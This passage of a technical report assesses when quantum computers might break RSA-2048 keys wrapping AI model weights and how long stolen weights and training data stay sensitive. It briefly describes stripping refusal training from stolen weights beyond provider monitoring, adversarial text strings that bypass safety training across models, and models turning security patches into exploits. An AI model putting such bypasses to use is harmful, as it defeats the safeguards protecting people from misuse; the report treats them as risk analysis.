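The companies' discoveries also make long scrutiny a little less reassuring. The companies say the weaknesses "have always existed", so the cryptographers who examined these systems before and after they came into use either missed them or kept quiet. If Schneier's source is right, cryptographers have studied the mathematical problem involved since 1985. Factoring has been studied for longer, but if AI has found something new in one of the two main foundations of public-key cryptography, that should make us less confident in the other.

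NIST has started to reconsider its timetable. According to Soghoian's summary, its 3 December statement said that the field should re-evaluate how long encryption vulnerable to quantum computers will remain adequate, and that NIST would soon publish a more aggressive schedule for retiring it. NIST may therefore bring forward its existing 2030 date for 112-bit strength. Publicly known mathematics does not establish the earliest date by which a well-funded attacker could read a file whose key a company wrapped with RSA-2048 this year. The dates calculated from the sieve are best treated as the latest, provided computing keeps getting cheaper at the assumed rate.

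## What would a quantum computer need to break RSA-2048?

In 1994 Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that factors a number in time polynomial in its length. Nobody has built a quantum computer that can run it on an RSA key. Recent designs for such a computer use between about 11,000 and a million physical qubits and would take from a few days to a century to factor RSA-2048. The smallest designs either run very slowly or depend on hardware that nobody has demonstrated.

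### How Shor's algorithm works

Like the sieves, Shor's algorithm looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by N. It gets them from a repeating pattern in the powers of some number. Modulo 15, the powers of 7 are

7, 4, 13, 1, 7, 4, 13, 1, ...

The remainders repeat every four steps, so the period is 4 and 7⁴ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 15. Since 7² leaves remainder 4, 4² also leaves remainder 1, so 15 divides 4² − 1 = (4 − 1)(4 + 1) = 3 × 5. Taking the greatest common divisor of each bracket with 15 gives the factors, 3 and 5.

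For a general N, the algorithm picks a random number a and finds the period r, the smallest power for which a^r leaves remainder 1. If r is even, N divides

(a^(r/2) − 1)(a^(r/2) + 1).

This fails if r is odd or if a^(r/2) leaves a remainder of N − 1 when divided by N. For example, with N = 15 and a = 14, the period is 2 and the gcds are 1 and 15, which don't help factor N. When N is a product of two odd primes, at least half of the possible choices of a avoid both problems.

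An ordinary computer can do all of this quickly except find the period. It can calculate any single power by repeated squaring, but the period for an RSA-2048 key can have about 600 digits, so the computer can't list the powers until they repeat.

A quantum computer stores data in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. Four qubits can hold a combination of all the numbers from 0 to 15, each with an amplitude, which can be pictured as an arrow with a length and a direction. Measuring the qubits gives just one of the numbers, and the square of its arrow's length is the probability of getting it. So although the machine can compute 7^x for every x at once, reading the result directly would reveal only one power. Shor's algorithm instead makes the arrows reinforce or cancel each other in a way that depends on the period:

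1. Put four qubits into an equal combination of x = 0 to 15.
2. Compute 7^x modulo 15 into a second set of qubits.
3. Measure the second set. If the result is 4, the first set now holds only 2, 6, 10 and 14, which are one period apart.
4. Apply the quantum Fourier transform to the first set. For each possible output y, this adds up one arrow for every remaining x, turned through xy/16 of a full circle.
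5. Measure the first set and divide the result by 16.

For y = 4, the arrows turn through 1/2, 1 1/2, 2 1/2 and 3 1/2 circles, so they all point the same way and reinforce each other. For y = 1, they turn through 1/8, 3/8, 5/8 and 7/8 of a circle and cancel. The arrows cancel for every y except 0, 4, 8 and 12, which are equally likely to be measured. Measuring 4 or 12 gives the fraction 1/4 or 3/4, whose denominator is the period. Measuring 8 gives 1/2, which suggests a period of 2, but an ordinary computer can check that 7² doesn't leave a remainder of 1. After an 8 or a 0, the quantum computer has to run again.

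A different remainder in step 3 would have shifted the surviving values of x, but this only turns all the arrows for a given y by the same angle. For a real key, the first set must be much longer and the peaks usually fall between whole numbers, but an ordinary computer can still recover the period from a measurement close to a peak.

Shor's original algorithm, unlike the sieves, has a running time that does not rest on unproven assumptions. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) formalises the argument for RSA-2048 in the proof-checking language Lean, and shows that a factoring attempt has at most a one-half chance of failing.

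### Longer keys gain little time

Going from RSA-2048 to RSA-4096 multiplies the number field sieve's work by almost 10^12. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* (Gidney and Ekerå, 2019) estimates that Shor's algorithm needs about 0.3n³ Toffoli gates for an n-bit key, so doubling the key length multiplies its work by eight. A Toffoli gate flips one bit if two others are both 1, and on most designs it takes more resources than any other operation.

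Craig Gidney of Google later found a design with fewer qubits, whose cost grows a little more slowly. These are the figures from Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*:

| Key length in bits | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 742 | 1.1 billion |
| 2,048 | 1,399 | 6.5 billion |
| 3,072 | 2,043 | 19 billion |
| 4,096 | 2,692 | 40 billion |
| 8,192 | 5,261 | 270 billion |

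Switching from RSA-2048 to RSA-4096 forces an attacker to use about twice as many logical qubits and six times as many gates. If a machine needed five days to break the shorter key, a larger machine working at the same speed would need about a month to break the longer one. Building the larger machine might delay an attacker by a few years, but that wouldn't protect weights that have to stay secret for decades.

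### Why AES-256 survives

Shor's algorithm works because the powers of a number repeat modulo the number being factored. Nobody knows of a similar pattern in AES that would reveal the key, so a quantum attacker would have to search for the key with Grover's 1996 algorithm.

Grover's algorithm starts with an equal combination of all K possible keys. Each key has an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability of measuring that key. Each step flips the sign of the correct key's amplitude and then reflects every amplitude about the average, which increases the correct key's amplitude by about 2/√K. After about 0.8 × √K steps, a measurement will almost certainly give the correct key. For AES-256, that is about 2^128 steps, which would take about 10^25 years at a million steps per second. Gidney's design would be slower than that, because it takes 25 microseconds to prepare the resource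 for one Toffoli gate, and testing an AES key needs thousands of these gates.

Using more machines helps less than it would in an ordinary search. The steps have to run one after another, so the attacker can only divide the keys among the machines, and a million machines finish only a thousand times sooner. Mathematicians have proved that no quantum algorithm can search an unstructured list substantially faster than Grover's. Somebody could still find a weakness in AES, but with the methods known today, a quantum attacker would attack the 256-byte RSA-wrapped key rather than the 2-terabyte weights file.

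### Why the machine needs so many qubits

Physical qubits make errors, and most estimates assume about one per thousand gates. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) states that a machine without error correction can execute only thousands of operations. Gidney's design needs about 700 million Toffoli gates in a single run.

Error correction spreads each logical qubit over many physical ones. The best-studied method, the surface code, arranges them in a square patch and repeatedly compares neighbouring qubits, which detects errors without revealing the data. If the physical error rate is below a threshold of roughly 1 percent, the logical qubit's error rate falls as the patch gets larger.

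Gidney calculates how many physical qubits each logical qubit needs. A run must keep up to 1,600 logical qubits intact for 12 hours, with a round of checks every microsecond, so there are about 7 × 10^13 chances for a logical qubit to fail. He aims for an error rate of 10^-15 per chance, which lets about 93 percent of runs finish without a logical error. At that rate, a logical qubit in active use needs 1,352 physical qubits. An idle one needs 430, because a second layer of error correction allows tighter packing, and most are idle at any moment. With the workspace that prepares the Toffoli gates, the total is 897,864 physical qubits.

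### How the estimates fell

The table gives the main published designs for factoring RSA-2048. The correction cycle is the time for one round of checks.

| Published | Type of machine | Physical qubits | Time | Error rate | Correction cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Superconducting grid | 20 million | 8 hours | 0.1% | 1 microsecond |
| May 2025 | Superconducting grid | under 1 million | under a week | 0.1% | 1 microsecond |
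| February 2026 | Fast qubits with longer connections | under 100,000 | about a month | 0.1% | 1 microsecond |
| March 2026 | Neutral atoms | 102,000 | 97 days | about 0.1% | 1 millisecond |
| March 2026 | Neutral atoms, smaller version | 13,255 | about 27 years | just under 0.1% | 1 millisecond |
| October 2026 | Superconducting cat qubits | 22,593 | 3.14 days | 0.05%, for one type of error | 1 microsecond |
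| November 2026 | Superconducting grid | under 1 million | 2.7 days | 0.1% | 1 microsecond |

Gidney made the same hardware assumptions in 2025 as he and Martin Ekerå did in 2019, so the twentyfold drop came from better algorithms and error correction. The largest change was in the arithmetic. The 2019 design multiplies 2,048-bit numbers, which takes about 6,200 logical qubits. The 2025 design follows an idea by Clémence Chevignard, Pierre-Alain Fouque and André Schrottenloher. It calculates remainders modulo about 20,000 small primes, one prime at a time, and adds each one's contribution to a running total. Because small errors in a sum don't multiply, the machine can keep only the leading 33 bits of the total.

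This version also relies on the unproven assumption that a suitable set of small primes is always easy to find. Gidney found one for the RSA-2048 challenge number in ten seconds on a 128-core computer, so difficulty finding the primes is unlikely to protect an RSA key. A full factorisation takes about nine 12-hour runs, or five days allowing for failed runs, which he rounds up to a week.

Gidney saw no way to reduce the number of qubits tenfold again without changing the hardware assumptions. Within a year, two groups changed those assumptions and proposed designs with about 100,000 qubits.

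### The designs near 100,000 qubits

The first came from the Australian company Iceberg Quantum in February 2026. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (Webster, Berent and colleagues, 2026) replaced the surface code with low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which store many logical qubits in one block and so need far fewer physical qubits for each. It kept the 0.1 percent error rate and the one-microsecond cycle. But LDPC codes need connections between non-adjacent qubits, and chips like Google's connect each qubit only to its four nearest neighbours.

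In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), Google's researchers objected that each qubit in the Pinnacle design needs ten connections, which have to cross each other, and that its codes lacked extensive simulations and efficient decoders (the programs that work out which errors have occurred). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, considered it serious work and the claim entirely plausible, though he hadn't checked the details. His main worry was also the connections, especially for superconducting qubits. Webster and colleagues partly anticipated this objection in their paper. The connections only have to reach across one block, whose size doesn't grow with the number of logical qubits, so the machine never needs to link every qubit to every other.

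The Pinnacle design loses much of its advantage on slower hardware. If each correction cycle takes a millisecond, finishing in a month requires 9.5 million qubits at an error rate of 0.1 percent, or 2.7 million at 0.01 percent.

The second design, published in March, came from Caltech and its start-up Oratomic. Its qubits are neutral atoms, which laser beams hold in place and can move during a computation to bring distant qubits together. This makes LDPC codes easier to use, but moving and reading atoms is slow. The figure in the paper's title, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026), is for breaking a 256-bit elliptic curve. The smallest version for RSA-2048 has 11,033 qubits. A version with 13,255 qubits takes about 0.13 seconds per Toffoli gate, and at that speed the 6.5 billion Toffoli gates in Gidney's circuit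 would take about 27 years.

One critic said that the smallest version would need 117 years to break RSA-2048 and that the paper lacked a consistent account of its resources. In a reply that rramadass quoted on an online forum, the authors objected that the critic had paired RSA-2048 with the smallest version, which is one extreme of the trade-offs the paper openly presents. They added that they had focused on elliptic curves and had said RSA would take 10 to 100 times longer. The critic's figure is about what the paper's own gate speeds imply, so it is a fair objection to the idea that 10,000 atoms could read an RSA-wrapped key in a useful time, but it doesn't apply to the 102,000-atom version.

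That version finishes in 97 days only if the machine can carry out up to 1,160 Toffoli gates at once. Earlier researchers had simulated the necessary operations about ten at a time, and Cain and colleagues call the estimate preliminary. They also assume a one-millisecond cycle, while cycles in a recent experiment on a smaller system took several milliseconds. But they expect that better error correction could make the computation at least ten times faster.

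*Factoring 2048 bit RSA integers with a half-million-qubit modular atomic processor* (2026) describes a third design, which links several smaller atom arrays with light. It needs about five times as many qubits as the Caltech design, but no single array has to hold all of them.

### Estimates from autumn 2026

The French company Alice & Bob builds cat qubits, superconducting qubits designed to make one of the two main kinds of error, the bit flip, extremely rare, so that error correction can focus on the other kind, the phase flip. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work at the company, estimated in October that 22,593 cat qubits could factor RSA-2048 in just over three days.

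This assumes that each qubit goes about 100 years between bit flips. A much smaller computation would need two months between flips, and even that is far longer than anyone has measured. If each qubit had a bit flip about once an hour, extra error correction would raise the number of qubits to about 45,000. That is still a small machine by the standards of 2025, so cat qubits could matter a great deal if Alice & Bob can also reduce the phase-flip rate to the assumed 0.05 percent.

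Two papers in November improved the circuit itself. Li, Wang and colleagues used language models to search for better circuits and found one that needs fewer than a billion Toffoli gates and about 2,400 logical qubits (*Reducing RSA-2048 Factoring Resources Below One Billion Toffolis*, 2026). Sharma and Lau noticed that the calculations for different primes repeatedly look up table entries at the same address, so one lookup can serve several primes (*Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, 2026). They estimate that the computation would take 2.7 days on Gidney's assumed hardware, still with under a million qubits, compared with 3.1 days for Gidney's own settings timed the same way. With 3.2 million qubits, it would take 16 hours.

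A circuit with fewer gates isn't faster on every machine. On the Caltech design with about 13,000 atoms, Sharma and Lau's best circuit takes 29.3 years, compared with 25.4 years for a tuned version of the older circuit. Their gate counts are also estimated from samples from each circuit, and a single extra run would raise the total for their largest circuit by a quarter.

### What the estimates leave out

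Gidney's design assumes that every qubit on the chip works. Ivezic (2026) objects in *Qubit Yield Is Missing From Headline CRQC Estimates* that real chips have defective qubits, and that working around them requires extra resources.

The error rate is a bigger source of uncertainty. According to *Standard estimators cannot represent fault-tolerant workloads at measured error rates* (2026), using error rates measured on superconducting qubits raises the median number of physical qubits needed for RSA-2048 to about 4.6 times the conventional estimate. The 90 percent interval spans a factor of about forty because the required patch size grows steeply as the error rate approaches the threshold, where small differences between chips greatly change the number of qubits needed.

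In late 2024 Google reported that it had used 101 qubits of its Willow chip to store one logical qubit, with an error rate of about 0.14 percent per cycle. The patch had distance 7, meaning it was roughly seven qubits wide, and each increase of two in the distance cut the error rate by a factor of 2.14. At that rate of improvement per step, reaching an error rate of 10^-15 would take a distance of about 81 and more than 13,000 physical qubits per active logical qubit. The better qubits Gidney assumes need a distance of 25 and a tenth as many physical qubits. An attacker would therefore need better qubits as well as a larger chip.

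### The machines that exist

Cain and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the most advanced quantum processors had at most a few hundred physical qubits. Neutral-atom experiments had carried out error-corrected computation on up to 500 qubits. Researchers had trapped 6,100 atoms in a single array but had not computed with them. Another group had made 360,000 of the light traps that hold atoms but had not put atoms in them. By July, *Strategic Plan for Neutral Atom Quantum Computation* (2026) put current systems at a few thousand qubits. That is within a factor of ten of the smallest designs for breaking RSA-2048, although running millions of accurate gates on an atom is much harder than holding it still.

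Making those gates more accurate may be harder than adding more of them. *Neutral Atom Quantum Computing* (2026), a review, reports that current gates work about 99.5 percent of the time, while company roadmaps generally assume more than 99.9 percent. The three main sources of error it lists are atoms decaying, laser noise and the atoms' motion, which together give an error rate of 0.25 to 0.4 percent. Getting below 0.1 percent may therefore take a different kind of gate. The review describes the roadmaps' dates as optimistic technical goals, not engineering commitments.

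Trapped-ion machines are more accurate than superconducting ones. Quantinuum's Helios, launched in November 2025, makes an error in about 0.08 percent of its two-qubit gates, which already meets the error rate that factoring estimates usually assume. But Helios has only 98 qubits, and ion machines typically run about a thousand times slower than superconducting ones.

IBM states its roadmap in logical qubits, which makes it easier to compare with the estimates. In June 2025 the company said it would build a machine with 200 logical qubits, able to run 100 million gates, by 2029. A successor planned for 2033 or later would have 2,000 logical qubits and run a billion gates. Sharma and Lau's circuit for breaking RSA-2048 uses 1,450 logical qubits and about 330 million Toffoli gates per run. The 2029 machine would have about a seventh of the logical qubits this circuit needs, and its successor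 would have enough. The successor might still fall short on gates, though not by much, because IBM's count includes other kinds of gate.

### Why small factorisations mean little

Experimenters first used Shor's algorithm to factor 15 in 2001, and 21 about a decade later. Sceptics sometimes extrapolate from these two results. In *quantum computers & crypto*, Van Meter (2021) quotes an exchange in which the cryptographer Peter Gutmann drew a line through them and joked that 1,024-bit keys would be safe until about the year 4000.

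A trend line through quantum factoring records is meaningless because hardware progress won't show up as a steady series of larger factorisations. Until error correction works at scale, a machine can't run enough gates to factor a large number. After that, the next steps are comparatively small. By Gidney's figures, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes only about twice as many logical qubits and six times as many gates as factoring a 1,024-bit one. The first factorisation of a large number could therefore come shortly before the first broken RSA-2048 key, leaving almost no time to act for an owner of recorded weights who waits for that warning.

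The small factorisations are also easy to fake. Someone who already knows the factors of N can choose a number *a* whose period is 2, and the quantum part then only has to produce a random bit. For N = 15, choosing *a* = 4 works, because 4² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 15. *Simple circuit "factors" arbitrarily large numbers* (2013) describes how three researchers replaced the quantum computer with coin tosses and "factored" 15, RSA-768 and a 20,000-bit number.

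Prizes for the largest factorisation have the same problem. The QDay Prize offered a reward for using Shor's algorithm to solve the largest problem possible on current machines. Gidney (2026) criticised the competition in *The predictable failure of the QDay Prize*, and its organisers accepted his criticism. Pappalardo and colleagues propose a 512-bit discrete logarithm with an 80-bit exponent as a better milestone. An ordinary computer can also solve it, but the quantum computation would use every component that an attack on RSA-2048 would need. On their design, it would take about 6,700 cat qubits and 21 minutes.

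### Claims to have broken RSA-2048 already

Several groups have said that they factored a 2,048-bit number on existing hardware, or soon could. In 2025 a team from Shanghai University reported doing it on a D-Wave machine, but the team had chosen two primes, p and q, that differed in only two binary digits. There are only about a million possible differences between such primes. For each difference d, an ordinary computer can check whether d² + 4N is a perfect square, where N = pq, because the correct d gives (p + q)². A laptop can check all of them in seconds. A properly generated RSA key doesn't have this weakness.

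In December 2022 a different Chinese group suggested that 372 qubits might be enough for RSA-2048. They had factored a 48-bit number by using ten qubits to speed up one step of a classical method. Nobody has shown that the classical method stays fast for large numbers, and the paper gave no running time for RSA-2048.

A claim in March 2026 had a similar flaw. Spencer (2026), commenting on Schneier's blog, explained that the new method relied on a classical computation whose length grows exponentially, and that the largest number its inventors had tested was 1363. Trial division by the first ten primes is enough to factor 1363, which is 29 × 47.

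None of these methods would help someone with a stolen wrapped key. Anyone who claims to have factored real RSA keys can prove it by publishing the factors of the RSA-2048 challenge number.

### When experts expect a code-breaking machine

The longest-running expert survey asks how likely it is that someone will build a quantum computer that can break RSA-2048 in 24 hours. In the latest edition, Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, 26 experts gave an average estimate of 28 to 49 percent within 10 years and 51 to 70 percent within 15. Each average is a range because the experts chose from bands of probability. According to *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years*, half of them put the 10-year chance at about 50 percent or more, and six put it above 70 percent.

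In Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2023*, the 10-year average was about 31 percent, up from 27 percent in 2022. The latest report is dated 9 March 2026, according to PostQuantum's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), so the experts answered before the Caltech, Alice & Bob and November papers appeared. They would probably give somewhat higher figures now. But the experts work in the field, and people who build quantum computers may be too hopeful about them.

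Groups with a direct stake tend to give earlier dates. Caltech (2026) said after its March paper that such computers could in theory be operational by the end of the decade. Project Eleven, a company that works to protect cryptocurrencies from quantum computers, uses 2033 as its baseline. Nikolas Breuckmann, a physicist at the University of Bristol who did not work on the March papers, told people with secrets to start looking for alternatives. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that some physicists suspected powerful machines were years rather than decades away.

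Aaronson declines to say when a quantum computer could break RSA-2048. In *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, he guessed that the March results might shorten the wait by a year, though nobody knows how long the wait is. Gidney doesn't expect a large enough machine by 2030, but he supports retiring vulnerable systems from that year because he would rather not depend on progress being slow.

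Even cautious forecasts give a substantial chance of a quantum attack well before about 2060, when hardware trends alone would bring the cost of using the number field sieve down to $31 billion. Elliptic curves will probably be broken first, because the resources Shor's algorithm needs depend mainly on key length, and elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys. Cain and colleagues estimate that a quantum computer with about 26,000 atoms could break a 256-bit curve in 10 days. Someone who has recorded both a company's network traffic and its RSA-wrapped backups might therefore be able to read the traffic several years before the backups.

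The survey's 24-hour limit also makes its dates too late for stored weights. The limit suits attackers who need to forge a signature or read a message while it still matters, but an attacker who has waited ten years for a model's weights can wait another 97 days, and needs to factor only one key to get them. Neither the Caltech machine nor the Pinnacle machine would count as breaking RSA-2048 by the survey's definition.

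## How long must weights and training data stay secret?

Data's secrecy period is how long it must stay unreadable to avoid harm, counted here from the day somebody copies it. A model's weights usually lose most of their commercial value within about a year, but some of its training data can stay sensitive for a lifetime.

### How fast a lead disappears

Stolen weights give a thief a commercial advantage only until anyone can download an equally good model. Several groups measure how far freely downloadable, or open-weight, models trail the best closed ones.

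For each major open model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights came out. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the best open model was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. Other major releases were further behind at launch, DeepSeek-R1 by 130 days and Amazon's Ergo by 175.

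Epoch AI estimates that the gap has averaged four months since January 2026, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The gap on that index was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI took eight and a half months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, so four months may understate how far ahead a single company is.

*How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or by accident, so private tests are probably a better guide to what a stolen model would be worth.

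Open models trail closed ones by somewhat more in cybersecurity than in general. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) compared models on a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's index. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that the best open model, GLM-5.3, scored 160. That put it between GPT-5.4, released in March, and GPT-5.5, released in April. The best closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores come from only a few tests.

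Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar gap for the earlier GLM-5.2. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the model 4 months behind on 70 short tasks and nearly 7 months behind on simulated attacks against whole networks. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

A leading rival would gain even less time from a theft than these figures suggest. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the ten best models were within about 0.2 units of each other. The frontier rises by 0.55 units a year on the same scale, so the gap is less than five months of progress.

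All these gaps start from a closed model's public release, but the weights exist before then. If a thief copies a model six months before its release and open models catch up eight months after the release, the stolen copy keeps its commercial value for 14 months.

### The falling cost of an equal model

A competitor can also train an equally good model from scratch, and this gets cheaper every year. Ho and colleagues estimated how much cheaper in three steps:

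1. They used 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, to place all the models on a single scale of capability.
2. They looked at three families of Llama models, each trained with a single recipe in several sizes. Capability rose by an average of 0.168 units each time training computation grew by a factor of e (about 2.7).
3. They measured how much the best models improved each year beyond what their extra computation explained. This came to 0.297 units.

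The computation needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of

exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6.

After two years, the same capability takes 6 × 6 = 36 times less computation. At this rate, a developer could match GPT-4, which reportedly cost $78 million to train, two years later for about $2.2 million, even if computing got no cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a 1.3-fold yearly gain in computation per dollar, which would lower the cost to about $1.3 million.

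The sixfold figure is very uncertain. One Llama family gives a factor of 4 a year and another gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. An earlier estimate was 3. These are the costs of matching a $78 million model after two years, without any gain from hardware:

| Yearly fall in computation | Total after two years | Cost of an equal model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $78 million |
| 3 times (earlier estimate) | 9 | $8.7 million |
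| 6 times (central estimate) | 36 | $2.2 million |
| 50 times (top of the range) | 2,500 | $31,000 |

The figure of 36 may also be too high for this purpose. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new training methods help large training runs much more than small ones. A developer who matches an old model with far less computation is doing a smaller run, and so benefits less from the new methods. Ho and colleagues assumed that the benefit was the same at every scale because they lacked the data to test this.

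A real case fits the central estimate fairly well. Twenty-one months after GPT-4 came out, DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model cost about $5.6 million, a fourteenth of GPT-4's reported cost. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, V3 matched GPT-4o, which was better than the original GPT-4. But the $5.6 million excludes the experiments before the final run, and a company without DeepSeek's expertise would have had to spend more.

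A buyer who only wants to use a model can run an open one instead of training their own. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an open model, and $85 with the closed models it was compared to. Once an open model is as good as the stolen one and cheap to run, the stolen weights have almost no commercial value.

### Harmful uses of old weights

A model that is no longer worth selling can still help somebody do harm. Companies limit misuse by monitoring requests, blocking some of them and banning users, but none of these measures work on a copy running on a thief's own computers. The copy keeps any training to refuse harmful requests, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often undo that training easily.

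The model also doesn't have to be the best available. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before the fixes reached users. Barry placed the same model six to seven months behind the frontier.

This is strong evidence that older models can be dangerous, but weaker evidence that old *stolen* models add much danger. Anybody can download GLM-5.3, so a thief gains little by decrypting a closed model of the same ability. A stolen model adds much danger only while it can do something harmful that open models can't. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open model for cyberattacks at its release, but was still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

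For cyberattacks, that difference will probably last a year or less, and defenders will also use newer models to fix the flaws that older ones can find. It could last longer in other fields. For example, if developers of open models filtered dangerous biology out of their training data, a stolen closed model could remain unusually useful to an attacker for years.

Old weights may also expose weaknesses in newer models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to find strings of text that bypassed the models' safety training. The same strings often worked on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though rarely on Claude. Successive models from one company may have more in common than models from different companies, because they often share training data and methods. But the experiment tested models of about the same age, so it doesn't show how many generations a shared weakness would last.

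### What weights reveal about training

AI companies guard their training methods closely. The evaluation group METR examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

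A thief can read some of a model's design directly from its weights, such as the number and size of its layers. Researchers have also recovered information about the training data:

- Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used a model's weights from before and after its final training to pick similar documents from the public web. A news classifier trained on those documents was 80 percent accurate, compared with 65 percent for randomly chosen documents and 88 percent for the real data.
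- *WARP* (2026) estimates how much of each kind of data went into a model. Its tests include GPT-2 Small, which is tiny by current standards.
- Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, got models to repeat examples from the later stages of training, which teach skills such as following instructions and solving maths problems. Another model trained on the extracted examples recovered a meaningful part of the original's performance.

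Barbero and colleagues' result is the most relevant to theft because developers regard this data as a major competitive asset. The method also relies on a kind of control over the input that a thief with the weights would have, but users of closed models normally don't. The extracted examples were often reworded or had different numbers, so checks for identical text would have missed at least nine-tenths of them.

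None of these experiments used a leading closed model, so they show only that the risk is real. Such secrets also lose value over time. If methods improve sixfold a year, a two-year-old recipe uses 36 times as much computation as a current one. It could still help a developer who is several years behind.

### Memorized text

Weights can also contain parts of the training data almost word for word. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books. They gave each model a short passage and calculated the probability that it would continue with the exact next 50 tokens. They repeated this every ten characters through each book and counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least 0.1 percent.

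Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. But Llama 3.1 70B had memorized *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* so thoroughly that it could produce nearly the whole text from the book's first few words.

If a model has memorized a medical record or a private conversation, its weights have to stay secret for as long as the record or conversation does. The evidence that models memorize their training data is strong for famous books and much weaker for private records. Models memorize repeated text more readily, and copies and quotations of *Harry Potter* are all over the internet, while a private record may appear in the training data only once. Companies can also remove personal details before training, but a company that trained on private records would still have to test its model before assuming that the weights contain none of them.

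### What could make the lead last longer

The short commercial period depends on other developers continuing to publish good models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that Washington had recently debated a ban on open weights and declined to impose one. An American ban would not bind Chinese developers, and no ban could recall models that people have already downloaded. A ban would therefore lengthen the secrecy period only for models better than the best open one at the time.

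Progress might also slow. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree on common limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. His counterpart at Anthropic responded by publishing comparable data and said he was eager to work on shared measures (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). If every developer slowed to half speed, a four-month lead would last eight months. But if only the leading companies slowed, open models would catch up sooner.

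These are proposals, and the recent trend is in the opposite direction. Mozilla calculates that the length of tasks open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

### Why training data can stay sensitive for decades

Much of a model's training data comes from the public web and was never secret. A company's selection of that data is valuable, and so are the examples it writes or buys for the later stages of training, but both go out of date along with the training methods.

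Those examples can be much easier to copy than the rest of the training data. The open model OLMo 2 was trained on 22.4 terabytes of text in its first stage, but its first round of instruction training used only 939,000 examples. At an assumed average of five kilobytes each, those examples would fill about 5 gigabytes.

Private information about people doesn't go out of date in this way, because an old diagnosis can be just as embarrassing after a better model is released. The law gives some idea of how long such information can matter. The main US health privacy rule, issued under HIPAA, protects a patient's records until 50 years after death. If a 30-year-old's records enter a dataset in 2026 and the patient lives to 80, the protection lasts until 2126. In England, health service guidance is to keep a family doctor's records until 10 years after the patient's death.

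HIPAA applies mainly to health providers, insurers and their contractors, and it stops applying to a record once they have removed identifying details in an approved way. But someone may still be able to identify the patient by combining the record with other data, and this gets easier as more data leaks. Genetic data can stay sensitive after the patient's death because it also contains information about children and grandchildren.

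The law sets no comparable period for chatbot conversations. Users ask about illnesses, affairs, debts and crimes, and a 20-year-old's questions could still cause them trouble 50 years later. The US government keeps individual census returns confidential for 72 years, although they are far less intimate than many chats.

Companies' retention rules are a poor guide to how long data must stay secret. In 2025 Anthropic said it would keep consumers' chats for up to five years if the users allowed training on them. Deleting the chats ends a thief's chance to copy them from the company, but doesn't remove copies already stolen. Legal disputes can also delay deletion. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats, including those that users had deleted, as possible evidence in a copyright case, and the order stayed in force for several months.

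For licensed material, the contract usually sets the term. Confidentiality agreements often last two to five years but protect trade secrets for as long as they remain secret. Copyright lasts much longer, until 70 years after the author's death in the United States and the European Union. A published book doesn't need to be kept secret during that time because anybody can buy it, but the owner of an unpublished archive or a paid database could lose sales for decades if the contents leaked.

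### Secrecy periods by asset

The periods marked with an asterisk are the author's own estimates. The others come from the measurements, laws or contract terms in the last column.

| Asset | Secrecy period | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of a newly released model, commercial value | 2 to 10 months | Good: several measurements of the gap to open models, including those of Raschka and Epoch AI |
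| Weights of an unreleased model, commercial value | 6 months to 2 years* | Moderate: the same gap plus the unknown time before release |
| Weights, harmful use | 1 to 3 years*, longer if open models lack the dangerous ability | Strong that older models can do harm; weak that stolen ones add much |
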